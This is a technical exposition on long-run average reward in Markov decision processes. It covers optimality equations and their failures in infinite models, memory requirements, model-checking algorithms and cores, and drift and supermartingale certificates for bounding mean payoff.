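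For finite MDPs, the optimality equations always have a solution, and any stationary policy that satisfies them is optimal (recalled in Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk, 2012, *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities*). If the best average differs between states, a second equation is needed.

A variant of the machine fault shows that an infinite MDP may have no solution. Suppose an initial inspection reveals how long the repair will take, and that the answer is n steps with probability 1/(n(n + 1)). The fault then has the same distribution of durations as before, but the state now records the time remaining. Each step of the repair costs 1, and the repaired machine costs nothing. The average cost is 0 from every state, so g = 0. If h is 0 for the repaired machine, the equation forces h(n) = n when n steps remain. Before the inspection, however,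 the expected bias is

Σ n · 1/(n(n + 1)) = 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

which is infinite. No finite h satisfies the equation.

In the version that records the elapsed time, again with a cost of 1 per step, the equation becomes h(i) = 1 + h(i + 1) · i/(i + 1). One can pick any h(1) and compute the rest, but the result is

h(i) = i(h(1) − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/(i − 1)),

which eventually becomes negative and falls without limit. Such a solution is of little use, because the standard proofs need an h that is bounded below. *On the Minimum Pair Approach for Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* shows that with a cost of i in state i, even a weaker inequality has no finite non-negative solution. Yet the model offers no choices, so its only policy is trivially optimal. What fails in this example is the usual method of proving optimality.

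A solution can also lead to the wrong policy. For the agent that chooses between staying and moving, the equation in terms of rewards is

g + h(i) = max(1 − 1/i + h(i), h(i + 1)).

The optimality equation has the solution g = 1 and h(i) = i, and g is the best average. But moving attains the maximum in the equation in every state, and an agent that always moves earns 0, the worst possible payoff. According to Feinberg and colleagues, a policy that satisfies the optimality equations is also optimal in infinite MDPs if the value and the bias are bounded. Here the bias is unbounded, as it is for many queues.

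For unbounded costs, researchers therefore often replace the equation by the optimality inequality

g + h(x) ≥ c(x, π(x)) + Σ_y P(y | x, π(x)) h(y), with h ≥ 0.

Applying the inequality n times and dividing by n bounds the average cost of π by g. Feinberg and colleagues prove that π is optimal if g equals the limit superior of (1 − α) times the lowest discounted cost as the discount factor α approaches 1. They mention an example by Cavazos-Cadena in which the inequality has a solution but the equation does not. *On the Optimality Equation for Average Cost Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and Liang, 2016) gives conditions under which the equation holds despite unbounded costs. It applies these conditions to inventory control, where the equation yields an optimal policy of ordering enough to bring the stock up to S whenever it falls below s.

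### How much memory a policy needs

The agent that stays i times in state i has to count its stays. A deterministic policy with m memory states can stay at most m − 1 times in any state before it moves on, unless it stays forever, so no deterministic policy with finite memory can reach 1.

Mayr and Munday determine how much memory countable MDPs require in general. They maximise the probability that the lim inf of the individual rewards (point payoff), running averages (mean payoff) or running totals (total payoff) is non-negative. This objective can rank policies very differently from expected value. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the staying-and-moving example makes staying earn −1/i and moving earn −1. The policy that counts its stays then achieves a non-negative mean payoff with probability 1, while a deterministic stationary policy does so with probability 0, however close its expected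 payoff is to the optimum.

Two simple kinds of infinite memory are a step counter, which records how many steps have passed, and a reward counter, which records the sum of rewards so far.

| Objective | Finitely many successors per state | Some states with infinitely many successors |
|---|---|---|
| Point payoff | No memory | Step counter |
| Mean payoff | Step counter and reward counter | Step counter and reward counter |
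| Total payoff | Reward counter | Step counter and reward counter |

The entries are the same for ε-optimal policies, whose probability of success is within ε of the best, and for optimal policies where they exist. Randomisation does not reduce the memory required. *Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives* (Mayr and Munday, 2021) explains that there is no weakest kind of infinite memory, so "requires a step counter" means only that a reward counter plus finite memory is not enough.

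Mayr and Munday show that a step counter and a reward counter together suffice for mean payoff by building a new MDP whose states also record the number of steps n and the total reward r. Each step of the new MDP has reward r/n, the running average of the original rewards, so the mean-payoff objective becomes a point-payoff objective. Point payoff needs at most a step counter, which the new states already contain.

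The proof that a step counter and finite memory are not enough uses an infinite series of rounds. In round n, the agent receives a reward of i · mₙ, where i is a random number between 0 and k(n) and mₙ is large enough to outweigh all earlier rewards. It then chooses a number j and receives a reward of −j · mₙ. If j is greater than i, the agent's running average drops to −1 or lower. If j is below k(n), the agent risks falling into a sink where every further step gives a reward of −1, and this risk is greater for smaller j. The agent should therefore choose j = i. Every round takes the same number of steps, so the agent cannot use a step counter to infer i. Since k(n) grows without limit, an agent with finite memory cannot distinguish at least two of the possible values of i in every round from some point on.

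Mayr and Munday choose the probabilities so that the risks of copying have a finite sum over all rounds, while the risks of confusing two numbers add up to infinity. The agent may skip early rounds. If it skips enough of them and copies from then on, it succeeds with probability as close to 1 as desired. An agent with finite memory succeeds with probability 0, even if it has a step counter.

A reward counter solves this problem because the agent can infer i from the total reward. In a twin construction, i affects the duration of the round rather than the total, so the agent needs a step counter instead. An MDP that begins with a coin toss between the two constructions requires both counters. For optimal policies, Mayr and Munday replace each fall into the sink with a penalty and a fresh copy of the whole MDP. The copying agent then succeeds with probability 1, while an agent with finite memory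 still succeeds with probability 0.

These results have little bearing on finite operating times, because k(n) grows so slowly in the construction that the argument starts to apply to a memoryless policy only at a round whose number has more than 1.6 million digits. The construction uses huge rewards for convenience, but the same results hold with at most two successors per state and rewards of −1, 0 and 1.

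### Where algorithms still exist

Even when we know how much memory a policy needs, an algorithm can find the policy only if the MDP has a finite description, which some unbounded models have. In a one-counter MDP, a finite MDP controls a single unbounded counter, much as the agent controls the length of the queue. *One-Counter Markov Decision Processes* (2010) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether some policy brings the counter to zero with probability 1. Energy MDPs treat the counter as a battery that must not run out. *MDPs with Energy-Parity Objectives* (2017) adds a second requirement, such as visiting a place infinitely often, and shows that deciding whether a policy can meet both with probability 1 is in NP ∩ coNP.

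A recursive MDP has a stack instead of a counter, like a program whose procedures call one another. *Recursive Markov Decision Processes and Recursive Stochastic Games* (2015) gives algorithms for the probability of termination when every procedure has a single exit. With several exits, no algorithm can decide whether the best probability of termination is 1. These results all concern reaching or avoiding a state, and they do not directly give the best mean payoff.

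Mean payoff is already uncomputable in general with two counters, even without randomness or choices. A finite controller with two counters that it can test for zero can simulate any computer program. Let the reward be 0 until the simulated program halts and 1 in every step afterwards. The mean payoff is then 1 if the program halts and 0 if it does not, so an algorithm that computed it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

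An infinite state space can also arise from a finite MDP when the agent cannot observe the state. Suppose a machine breaks down silently with probability 0.1 per step, and only an inspection reveals this. After n steps without an inspection, the agent's belief that the machine works is 0.9ⁿ, so a machine with two states produces infinitely many beliefs. If the agent plans with beliefs as states, it faces an infinite MDP. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (1999) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every finite model of this kind, whether some policy has an average reward above a given threshold. Approximating the best average is also undecidable.

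### Assumptions that restore order

A common assumption is that costs grow with the state. *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* requires that, for every number z, the cost is at least z outside some finite set of states. A policy that lets the state run off to infinity then has infinite average cost. The assumption excludes all bounded costs, including those in the queue where only service has a cost and the 0/1 reward for failure from the previous section. An operator who wants to limit the fraction of time in failure could add a small cost per waiting job, but this changes the objective.

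*On the Minimum Pair Approach for Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* also relies on growing costs. Under some further conditions, it proves that a stationary policy and a stationary distribution together attain the lowest possible average cost. The guarantee applies to starting states drawn from that distribution. In the machine-fault example, the distribution puts all its probability on the working state, so the guarantee does not cover starting with a broken machine.

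The Bayesian learning paper also assumes that each state can lead to only finitely many next states, and that the total number of jobs can rise by at most a fixed amount per step. These assumptions fit most queues, but they exclude arrival batches of unbounded size and the inspection that can reveal an arbitrarily long repair.

Existence proofs based on discounting use another condition. The difference between the best discounted cost from each state and the lowest such cost from any state must stay bounded as the discount factor approaches 1. This excludes the machine fault with a cost of 1 per step, where the difference grows without bound because the expected repair time is infinite.

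Geometric ergodicity is a direct stability assumption that the distribution of the state approaches a stationary distribution exponentially fast. Transient and null recurrent chains violate it. For a single policy, it can often be proved with a drift condition, which bounds the expected one-step change of a function of the state. According to *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies*, proofs that solve the optimality equation as a fixed-point problem require geometric ergodicity to hold uniformly over all deterministic stationary policies. This excludes even the running example, because constant weak service is one of these policies. *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* avoids the problem by requiring stability only for the policies that its learner may use.

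Xia and colleagues instead require the average cost to be continuous in the policy. With finitely many actions per state, this guarantees an optimal stationary policy, even if costs are unbounded in both directions. For queues, they require that long lines contribute little to the average under every allowed policy. The running example satisfies this if the operator forbids weak service whenever more than ten jobs are waiting. Beyond that length, each additional job multiplies the stationary probability by at most 2/3, whatever the agent does. The operator can enforce this restriction in the controller without knowing which remaining policy is best.

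## How does a model checker bound the mean payoff of a known finite model?

The difficulties of the previous section do not arise in a finite MDP with known probabilities. A model checker, a program that computes properties of an explicit model, can bound the best mean payoff in three steps, following the end-component formula given earlier. It finds the maximal end components, bounds the best mean payoff within each, and works out which ones the agent should try to reach. The result is an interval certified to contain the best mean payoff, and a policy whose mean payoff is at least the lower end of that interval.

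### Finding the components

The first step uses only which transitions are possible and ignores their probabilities. The standard algorithm divides the states into groups within which every state can reach every other. It then deletes each action that could lead out of its group, because an agent that takes such an action can't be sure of staying in the group. Deletions may cut connections inside a group, so the algorithm repeats the division and deletion until nothing changes. For the robot on two floors, it deletes the slide from the upper floor.

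Brázdil and colleagues point out that the union of two overlapping end components is itself an end component, so no state belongs to two maximal end components. Some states belong to none, such as those in a corridor that the robot can pass through only once. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it needs the whole model in memory.

### Bounding the average within a component

Value iteration computes vₙ(s), the highest expected total reward over n steps from state s. It starts with v₀ = 0 and repeats the update

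vₙ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) vₙ₋₁(s′) ].

Let m be the smallest increase vₙ(s) − vₙ₋₁(s) over all states of the component, and M the largest. The best average g always lies between m and M. Adding a constant to every entry of vₙ₋₁ adds the same constant to every entry of vₙ, and raising some entries of vₙ₋₁ never lowers any entry of vₙ. So if one round adds at most M everywhere, every later round does too. After k more rounds the totals have grown by at most kM, or M per round, so g is at most M. By the same argument, a policy that always takes the actions that attained the maximum in round n has an average of at least m, so g is at least m.

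The difference M − m is called the span. Once it is below ε, every number between m and M is within ε of the best average, and value iteration can stop.

Suppose a working machine earns 1 per step and breaks with probability 0.2, while a broken one earns nothing and is repaired with probability 0.5. The true mean payoff is 5/7, or about 0.714.

| Round | Increase from "working" | Increase from "broken" | Span |
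|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.722 | 0.695 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.7166 | 0.7085 | 0.0081 |

After five rounds, the increases enclose the true average in an interval less than 0.01 wide. Dividing the total reward by 5 instead gives 0.80 for the working state and 0.51 for the broken one.

The bounds are always correct, but they may fail to converge if the component is periodic. Suppose the machine alternates strictly between working and broken. The increases then alternate between 1 and 0 in one round and 0 and 1 in the next, so the span stays at 1. The usual fix is to add a self-loop to every state. If the machine remains in its current state with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves as before, it still spends half its time working, and both increases are 0.5 in the second round, which is the exact mean payoff. The fix slows convergence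 if the component was not periodic. In the first machine example, each round multiplies the span by 0.3, but with the self-loops it would multiply it by 0.65.

The span rule requires all states to have the same best average, which is true within an end component but not in general. If one component is worth 5 and another 10, m can never rise above 5 and M can never fall below 10. Puterman's 1994 textbook conjectured that for general MDPs one could stop when the span stops changing. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* refutes this with a two-state model in which the best average is 10 from both states. The increases are 9 and 10 in both of the first two rounds, so the conjectured rule stops there, although the 9 should be 10. Scaling up the rewards makes the error arbitrarily large. The rule also failed on a client-server model with 960 states, where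 it stopped the computation after 10 seconds, although an hour was not enough to reach the requested precision.

### Choosing between components

The model checker now replaces each component with a single state and keeps only the actions that leave it. It also adds a "stay" action, which represents remaining in the component forever and collecting its average reward. This action ends the run in one of two new states, a good sink or a bad sink. If the component's average reward is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the stay action leads to the good sink with probability 0.7 and to the bad sink with probability 0.3. The best mean payoff of the original MDP then equals the highest probability of reaching the good sink, so the last step is a reachability problem, even if the agent can move back and forth between components by chance.

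Since values become probabilities, the model checker has to rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. For the queue with a cap of 100 jobs, it can use the reward (100 − x)/100, where x is the queue length, which turns a mean length of 1 into a value of 0.99. Rewards for the uncapped queue can't be rescaled this way because its length has no upper bound.

Usually the model checker has only a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each component, so it adds a third sink, called the unknown sink. The stay action leads to the good sink with probability l, to the bad sink with probability 1 − u and to the unknown sink with probability u − l. The highest probability of reaching the good sink is a lower bound on the best mean payoff. The highest probability of reaching either the good or the unknown sink is an upper bound.

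Suppose the agent has two actions at the start. Action a leads with equal probability to a component worth between 0.85 and 0.95 or to one worth exactly 0.2. Action b leads to a component worth between 0.59 and 0.61.

| Action | Good sink | Unknown sink | Bad sink | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.525 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.525 to 0.575 |
| b | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.59 to 0.61 |

Even if the unknown part turns out as well as possible, a has a value of at most 0.575, so b is certainly the better action. The model checker can stop working on the components behind a, although it has bounded the value of one of them only to within 0.1. It can report a best mean payoff of 0.60 with an error of at most 0.01.

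### Why upper bounds can get stuck

To solve the reachability problem, the model checker gives every state a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, except for the sinks, whose values are known. It then updates both bounds repeatedly. A state's new bound is the best value among its actions, where an action's value is the probability-weighted average of its successors' bounds.

The lower bounds converge to the correct values, but the upper bounds may not if the model checker has not merged the states of a component. For example, suppose a component has two unmerged states, x and y. In each state the agent can either move to the other one or take the stay action, which is worth at most 0.61. Both upper bounds start at 1. For x, staying gives a bound of 0.61 and moving to y gives a bound of 1, so the upper bound of x remains 1. The same holds for y, so further updates never lower either bound.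 Yet an agent that only moves back and forth never reaches the good sink. Any common value between 0.61 and 1 solves the equations for the upper bounds, but only the smallest solution is correct.

Brázdil and colleagues identify end components as the only cause of this problem. One remedy is to collapse each component into a single state, as above, which removes the actions that lead back into it. The other is deflation, which keeps the states separate but lowers their upper bounds to the value of the best action that leaves the component, counting the stay action as one that leaves. In the example, deflation lowers both bounds to 0.61 in one step. Agarwal and colleagues use deflation when they must learn the transition probabilities from samples, because an apparent component may later turn out to have another exit.

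Value iteration could also work without upper bounds, because the number of rounds it needs has a known limit. But this limit is exponential, and Brázdil and colleagues consider it far too pessimistic for most models.

### Exploring only part of the model

With valid bounds, an algorithm can leave much of a model unexplored, because the bounds 0 and 1 are always correct for an unvisited state. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* uses this property in an "on-demand" algorithm that constructs the model during the computation.

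The algorithm simulates a run from the initial state, always taking the action with the highest upper bound. If this action is worse than it looked, its upper bound falls until the algorithm chooses another. When a run ends in the unknown sink, the algorithm returns to the component where the run took the stay action and continues value iteration there until the gap between the component's bounds has halved. When a run keeps returning to the same state, the algorithm looks for end components in the explored part and collapses them. After each run, it updates the bounds along the path, from the last state back to the first, and begins another run. It stops once the bounds at the initial state are less than 2ε apart and returns their midpoint.

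The simulation only determines where the algorithm calculates. Each update uses the exact transition probabilities, so the bounds are certain, and only the running time depends on chance. A user who stops the algorithm early still gets a correct but wider interval.

This saves work in two ways. First, the algorithm never has to construct components that contribute too little to matter. For a precision of 0.1, it can skip a component with rewards of at most 20 that no policy reaches with probability above 0.001, because that component contributes at most 0.02 to the mean payoff. Second, the algorithm ignores components that can't affect the answer. In the example with actions a and b, suppose we know only that the better component behind a has a value of at most 1. Action a is then worth at most 0.6, so the best mean payoff lies between 0.59 and 0.61. This proves that b is within 0.02 of the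 best action, though not that b is the best.

The results of the benchmarks in the 2017 paper depend heavily on the model. The benchmarks use a precision of 10⁻⁶ and limits of one hour and 8 GB of memory. In the table, "component by component" means the program analyses the full model in the three steps above.

| Model | States | Component by component | On demand | States explored on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
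| Investor in a stock market | 6,688 | 8.8 s | 18.7 s | Not reported |
| Dining philosophers | 93,068 | 70 s | Over an hour | Not reported |
| Mutual exclusion | 668,836 | 820 s | Over an hour | Not reported |
| Sensor network, small | 7,860 | 18.9 s | 20.1 s | 3,281 (42%) |
| Sensor network, larger | 77,766 | 2,293 s | 37.2 s | 10,941 (14%) |
| Zeroconf, smaller | 3,001,911 | Out of memory | 5.1 s | 481 (0.016%) |
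| Zeroconf, larger | 4,730,203 | Out of memory | 16.6 s | 873 (0.018%) |

The Zeroconf protocol lets devices choose network addresses without a central server. Most of its states can arise only after several address collisions and lost messages, so the algorithm rarely has to explore them. The dining philosophers and the mutual-exclusion protocol are each a single end component, so the on-demand algorithm has to explore the whole component and also spend time on simulations. MultiGain, a linear-programming tool, did not finish within an hour on these two models either.

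The running time also depends on how the simulation picks successors. The times in the table are for a rule that favours successors whose bounds are far apart. When the simulation followed the transition probabilities, the larger Zeroconf model took 1,831 seconds rather than 16.6.

The component-by-component times come from a program that solved the reachability problem with a version of value iteration that stops when the values hardly change. This stopping rule is unsound, but *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* reports no wrong results from it, and a version with certified bounds took about as long.

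### Cores

On-demand value iteration explores the states it needs to answer one question, and a different reward function may require other states. *Of Cores* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2019) instead looks for a part of the model that can be used to answer many questions. This part, called an ε-core, is a set of states that the system leaves with probability below ε under every policy.

Their example is a flight during which cosmic radiation may flip a bit in the computer's memory, with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The recovery procedure may involve millions of states. For ε = 10⁻⁶, a core can omit all of them, so six states are enough however large the procedure is.

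A core also gives bounds on the mean payoff. If all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the model checker gets a lower bound by treating everything outside the core as worth r_min, and an upper bound by treating it as worth r_max. Since the system leaves the core with probability below ε, the two bounds differ by less than ε(r_max − r_min).

Finding the smallest core is hard because whether a state can be omitted depends on which others are omitted. Suppose that one policy can reach two states with probability ε/2 each. A core may omit either state but not both, since the probability of leaving the core would then be ε. Křetínský and Meggendorfer show that deciding what to omit under many such constraints is as hard as the vertex-cover problem from graph theory, and therefore NP-complete. They instead use simulation to find a small core that may not be the smallest. Their algorithm adds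 the states it visits to the core and keeps an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unexplored state. It stops when this bound falls below ε at the initial state.

Because a core serves many questions, it can include states that a particular question doesn't need. In the example with actions a and b, an agent that picks a reaches each component behind it with probability 1/2. Every core with ε ≤ 1/2 therefore contains states from both components, even though the on-demand algorithm can ignore most of their details. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that for every set of states that is not a core, at least one reachability question can't be answered to within ε from that set. An earlier version of *Of Cores* claimed that precise answers to almost any question require a core, which they later corrected with a counterexample in which one action is good enough to make another irrelevant.

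Small cores were also uncommon in the standard benchmark suite of the model checker PRISM. Křetínský and Meggendorfer's best sampling rule found cores smaller than the full model in only 6 of 20 model families. They explain that most of these benchmarks are abstract protocols with few unlikely events, and that many consist of a single end component. They expect more savings for models with hardware faults, sensor noise or transmission errors. Their results for Zeroconf and a file-transfer protocol support this, but two protocols are not much evidence for real systems in general.

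### When the model is a single component

Within an end component, some policy gets from any state to any other with probability 1. So if a policy can reach one state of the component with probability at least ε, some policy can reach each of its other states with at least that probability, and a core must contain the whole component. If the entire MDP is one end component, its only core is the full model.

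This holds even for states the system hardly ever visits. With a cap of 100 jobs and constant fast service, the queue is full in about 4 out of 10³¹ steps, but every run eventually fills it. If the server failed permanently when the queue filled, the mean payoff would depend only on what happens after the failure. A model checker that has not examined the full queue can't rule this out, so it can't give a useful bound on the mean payoff. To leave out such states safely, it needs information about how the system returns from them, which is also the main issue in truncating infinite models.

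Křetínský and Meggendorfer propose to limit the time horizon instead. An n-step core is a set of states that, under every policy, the system leaves within the first n steps with probability below ε. If the queue starts empty, lengths 0 to 44 form such a core for n = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶. Leaving this set takes at least 45 arrivals, and the probability of that many arrivals in 100 steps is below 10⁻⁶, whatever the service.

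The stability of a core describes how the probability of leaving it grows after step n. In the queue, an agent that always uses weak service has a more than 99% probability of leaving the core within 1,000 steps, so the core is unstable. If the operator forbids weak service, the probability of leaving is still below 0.002% after 10,000 steps, so the same 45 states describe the system well for much longer than the original 100 steps.

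Křetínský and Meggendorfer computed both kinds of core for ε = 10⁻⁶, with a 15-minute time limit. The times in brackets include constructing the model or core.

| Model | All states | Core | 100-step core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf | 4.7 million (120 s) | 766 (1 s) | 1,192 (1 s) |
| File transfer | 261,323 (8 s) | 1,437 (1 s) | 1,336 (under 1 s) |
| One-way flight | Out of memory | 6 (under 1 s) | 6 (under 1 s) |
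| Return flights | Out of memory | Over 15 min | 32 (under 1 s) |
| Wireless network | 345,000 (8 s) | 345,000 (74 s) | 35,998 (46 s) |
| Cell cycle | 2.3 million (118 s) | Over 15 min | 36,613 (13 s) |

If the plane keeps flying back and forth, a bit flip eventually happens with probability 1, and if recovery can fail, so does a crash. Every policy then has the same long-run outcome, even one that crashes the plane on purpose. The 100-step core avoids this by leaving out the recovery procedure.

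In the wireless network, the probability of leaving the 100-step core rises between steps 200 and 400, then stays at about 1.7% through step 10,000. The core, about a tenth of the states, therefore accounts for most of the network's behaviour over that time. However, finding it took longer than constructing all 345,000 states, so using the core saves time overall only if it shortens later calculations enough. In a smaller version of the cell-cycle model, the probability of leaving keeps rising and reaches about 5.5% after 500 further steps, but a 200-step core with 7,769 states still gave close bounds on a 1,000-step reachability question. This took 3 seconds in total, compared with 62 for the full model of 431,101 states.

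An n-step core can also bound the average reward over N steps, again by assigning the lowest and highest rewards to everything outside the core. It does not in general bound the mean payoff, but the finite average may be more relevant to an operator who cares about the first 10,000 steps.

### What the tools guarantee

Andriushchenko and colleagues list the guarantees that tools gave for average reward as of 2023:

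| Tool | Method for average reward | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | Value iteration or linear programming | Within ε, or exact with fractions |
| PET | Value iteration with partial exploration | Within ε |
| MultiGain | Linear programming | Exact up to floating-point rounding |
| mcsta | Value iteration or linear programming | Within ε |
| Tempest | Value iteration | None |
| PRISM-games | Not stated | None |

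Tempest and PRISM-games work on stochastic games, in which the agent faces an opponent, while mcsta covers continuous-time models. PRISM itself did not take part in this category, but it may still be able to compute average rewards, since participation was voluntary and MultiGain is an extension of PRISM. PET grew out of the partial-exploration algorithms described above.

In their speed comparison on 20 MDPs, Storm used its default value iteration with a guaranteed precision and was fastest on 19. PET was fastest on the other, a model with 119,305 states, because it had to explore only a very small part of the model. PET took 41.5 seconds, Storm 41.8 seconds and MultiGain about 40 minutes. On a consensus protocol with 104,576 states, Storm took 4.8 seconds, MultiGain 190 seconds and PET 75 minutes.

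## How can an infinite model be verified when its dynamics are known?

The tools in the previous section need a finite model, so they don't apply to the uncapped queue or to continuous systems. If the transition probabilities are known, one can still bound the mean payoff by checking a single inequality in every state. The same inequality bounds the error from truncating a model to finitely many states, and a similar one can be used to prove requirements such as returning to a charger infinitely often.

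### The drift bound

Let c(x) ≥ 0 be the cost of a step in state x. Suppose we have a function V ≥ 0 and a number g such that, in every state x,

E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) − c(x) + g.

For a single policy, this is the earlier optimality inequality with V in place of h. In each step from a state x, V changes by at most g − c(x) on average. Since V is never negative, the long-run average cost is at most g.

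The proof is a short sum. Let Xₜ be the state after t steps. Taking expectations and rearranging gives

E[c(Xₜ)] ≤ E[V(Xₜ)] − E[V(Xₜ₊₁)] + g.

When we add this up for t = 0, 1, …, n − 1, all the values of V cancel except the first and the last:

E[c(X₀) + … + c(Xₙ₋₁)] ≤ V(X₀) − E[V(Xₙ)] + ng ≤ V(X₀) + ng.

Dividing by n shows that the expected average cost over the first n steps is at most g + V(X₀)/n. The second term vanishes as n grows, so the long-run expected average cost is at most g. Neither bound requires a stationary distribution or a finite model.

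For the queue under constant fast service, the cost is x and we can try V(x) = 2.5x². If jobs are waiting, V rises by 2.5(2x + 1) with probability 0.2 and falls by 2.5(2x − 1) with probability 0.4. The expected change is

0.5(2x + 1) − (2x − 1) = −x + 1.5.

For the empty queue, the expected change is 0.5, which is also below 1.5, so the inequality holds with g = 1.5 and the mean length is at most 1.5. With V(x) = 2.5x² + 2.5x, the expected change is exactly −x + 1 at every length, including zero, and g = 1 is the true mean. This V is the bias from the first section. Any other V that satisfies the inequality gives a valid but usually looser bound. If the queue starts with ten jobs, V is 275, so the expected average length over the first 10,000 steps is at most 1.03.

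The condition V ≥ 0 is essential. Under weak service, V(x) = −5x² satisfies the inequality with g = −1, which without this condition would wrongly imply that a line that grows forever has an average length of at most −1. Because this V falls without limit, the total cost can exceed the sum of the g allowed at each step.

The bound applies to expected averages. For a policy with memory, a statement about individual runs needs a further argument.

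### Bounds for an agent that is still learning

If the inequality holds for every action in every state, the bound covers any agent. The proof doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, because whatever a learner has seen so far, it chooses an action or a random mixture of actions, and the inequality holds for each of them. If the inequality holds only for the actions of one policy, the bound covers only that policy.

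No such V exists for the queue as it stands, because constant weak service has an infinite average cost. But suppose the operator again forbids weak service whenever more than ten jobs are waiting. Let y be the number of jobs above ten, with y = 0 if there are ten or fewer, and let V = 5y(y + 1). Since V never falls as the line gets longer, the slowest permitted service is always the worst case:

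| Jobs waiting | Slowest permitted service | Expected change in V | Limit with g = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Weak | 0 | 12 − x, at least 3 |
| 10 | Weak | 2 | 2 |
| 10 + y | Slow | 2 − y | 2 − y |

A learner that starts with an empty line therefore has an expected average line length of at most 12 over any number of steps from the start. This bound is close to the best possible, because an agent that always uses the slowest permitted service has a mean line length of about 11.0.

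This guarantee applies to the learning phase. The rule still lets the learner find the best policy, since fast service is always available. But the guarantee limits only the average. Under the slowest permitted service, the line holds more than ten jobs about half the time, so an operator who counts such lines as failures needs a stricter rule.

### Cutting the model off

Suppose the queue uses slow service, and a modeller caps it at 20 jobs by turning away further arrivals. Without the cap, the queue eventually exceeds 20 jobs with probability 1, on average about 149,000 steps after starting empty, so the lengths from 0 to 20 are not a core as defined in the previous section. The cap still has almost no effect on long-run averages.

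Take a run of the real queue and delete every step with more than 20 jobs. The line can come back from 21 jobs only by way of 20, so the remaining steps form a run of the capped queue. The deleted steps make up a fraction

π(21) + π(22) + … = (2/3)²¹ ≈ 0.0002

of the total. The real average is a weighted mean of the capped average, with weight 1 − (2/3)²¹, and the average over the deleted steps, with weight (2/3)²¹. For any reward between 0 and 1, the cap thus changes the average by at most 0.0002. The error can be larger if rewards are unbounded. The mean length falls from 2 to about 1.996, because the deleted steps have 23 jobs on average.

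Faster service never makes long lines more frequent, so the same limit holds for every stationary policy that uses only slow and fast service. A model checker can compute the best average for the capped model, which has 21 states, and the result is within 0.0002 of the best these policies can achieve in the infinite model.

This calculation used the stationary distribution, which most models don't offer in closed form. A drift condition can take its place. Let V(x) = 1.4ˣ. Under slow service, the expected value of V after one step is about 0.9943V(x) if jobs are waiting, and 1.08 if the line is empty. At every length,

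E[V(next)] ≤ V(x) − V(x)/175 + 15/175.

This is the drift inequality with cost V(x)/175 and g = 15/175, so the long-run average of V is at most 15. V is at least 1.4²¹, or about 1,171, whenever more than 20 jobs are waiting. By Markov's inequality, this happens at most 15/1,171 of the time, or about 1.3%.

The true figure is 0.02%, so the bound is about 60 times too large. The modeller can compensate by using a larger model. With a cap of 40 jobs, the same V limits the fraction above the cap to about 0.0015%. The inequality also holds for fast service because V increases with queue length. The tail bound therefore covers any agent that avoids weak service, even one with memory.

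The deletion argument was easy because the queue always returns through the same state. If a system can return through many states, the modeller can calculate the average twice, choosing the return states first to minimise it and then to maximise it, which gives a lower and an upper bound. If no drift condition holds, as under constant weak service, the fraction of time outside the model may be 1, and the capped model then gives no information about the real average.

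### Certificates for requirements on infinite runs

An omega-regular specification is a requirement on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check, such as "visit the charger again and again and never enter the stairwell". Researchers use supermartingale certificates to prove that infinite models meet such requirements. In its basic form, a certificate is a function of the state whose expected value does not increase from one step to the next.

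*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced the first certificates that cover all omega-regular specifications. It expresses a specification using Streett pairs, which are pairs of sets of states (A, B). A run satisfies a pair if it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. For example, if A contains all states and B is the charger, the robot must return to the charger infinitely often.

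A Streett supermartingale is a function V ≥ 0 that meets three conditions, for some constants ε > 0 and M > 0:

- in states that belong to A but not to B, V falls by at least ε on average
- in states that belong to B, V rises by at most M on average
- in all other states, V does not rise on average.

If such a function exists, the system satisfies the pair with probability 1. If a run visited B finitely often and A infinitely often, then from some point on V would, on average, never rise and would fall by ε infinitely often. This is impossible for a function that can't go below zero. A convergence theorem by Robbins and Siegmund makes this argument rigorous.

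In an example by Abate and colleagues, a process starts at 0 and either counts up through the positive numbers or counts down through the odd negative ones, each with probability 1/2. The number must be even infinitely often or eventually stay negative. The pair consists of the non-negative numbers and the even numbers, and the certificate is V = 1 for odd numbers and V = 0 for even ones. Each positive odd number is followed by an even one, so V falls by 1. On the negative branch V stays at 1, as the third condition permits.

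More complicated requirements depend on what has happened so far. An automaton records this history in its state as it reads the run, so the certificate depends on both the system's state and the automaton's. If the automaton has several pairs, each needs its own function. The conditions only have to hold within a supporting invariant, a set of states that contains the initial state and that the system never leaves. Without one, the proof could fail because of states the system can never reach.

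These conditions have the same form as the drift inequality, and adding them up gives a result about averages too. When A contains all states, n steps from X₀ satisfy

ε · E[steps outside B] ≤ V(X₀) + M · E[steps in B].

Dividing by n shows that the long-run fraction of time in B is at least ε/(ε + M). In the queue under fast service, with B as the empty line, the function V(x) = x falls by 0.2 on average while jobs are waiting and rises by 0.2 when the line is empty. The bound is therefore 1/2, which is the exact long-run fraction of time the line is empty.

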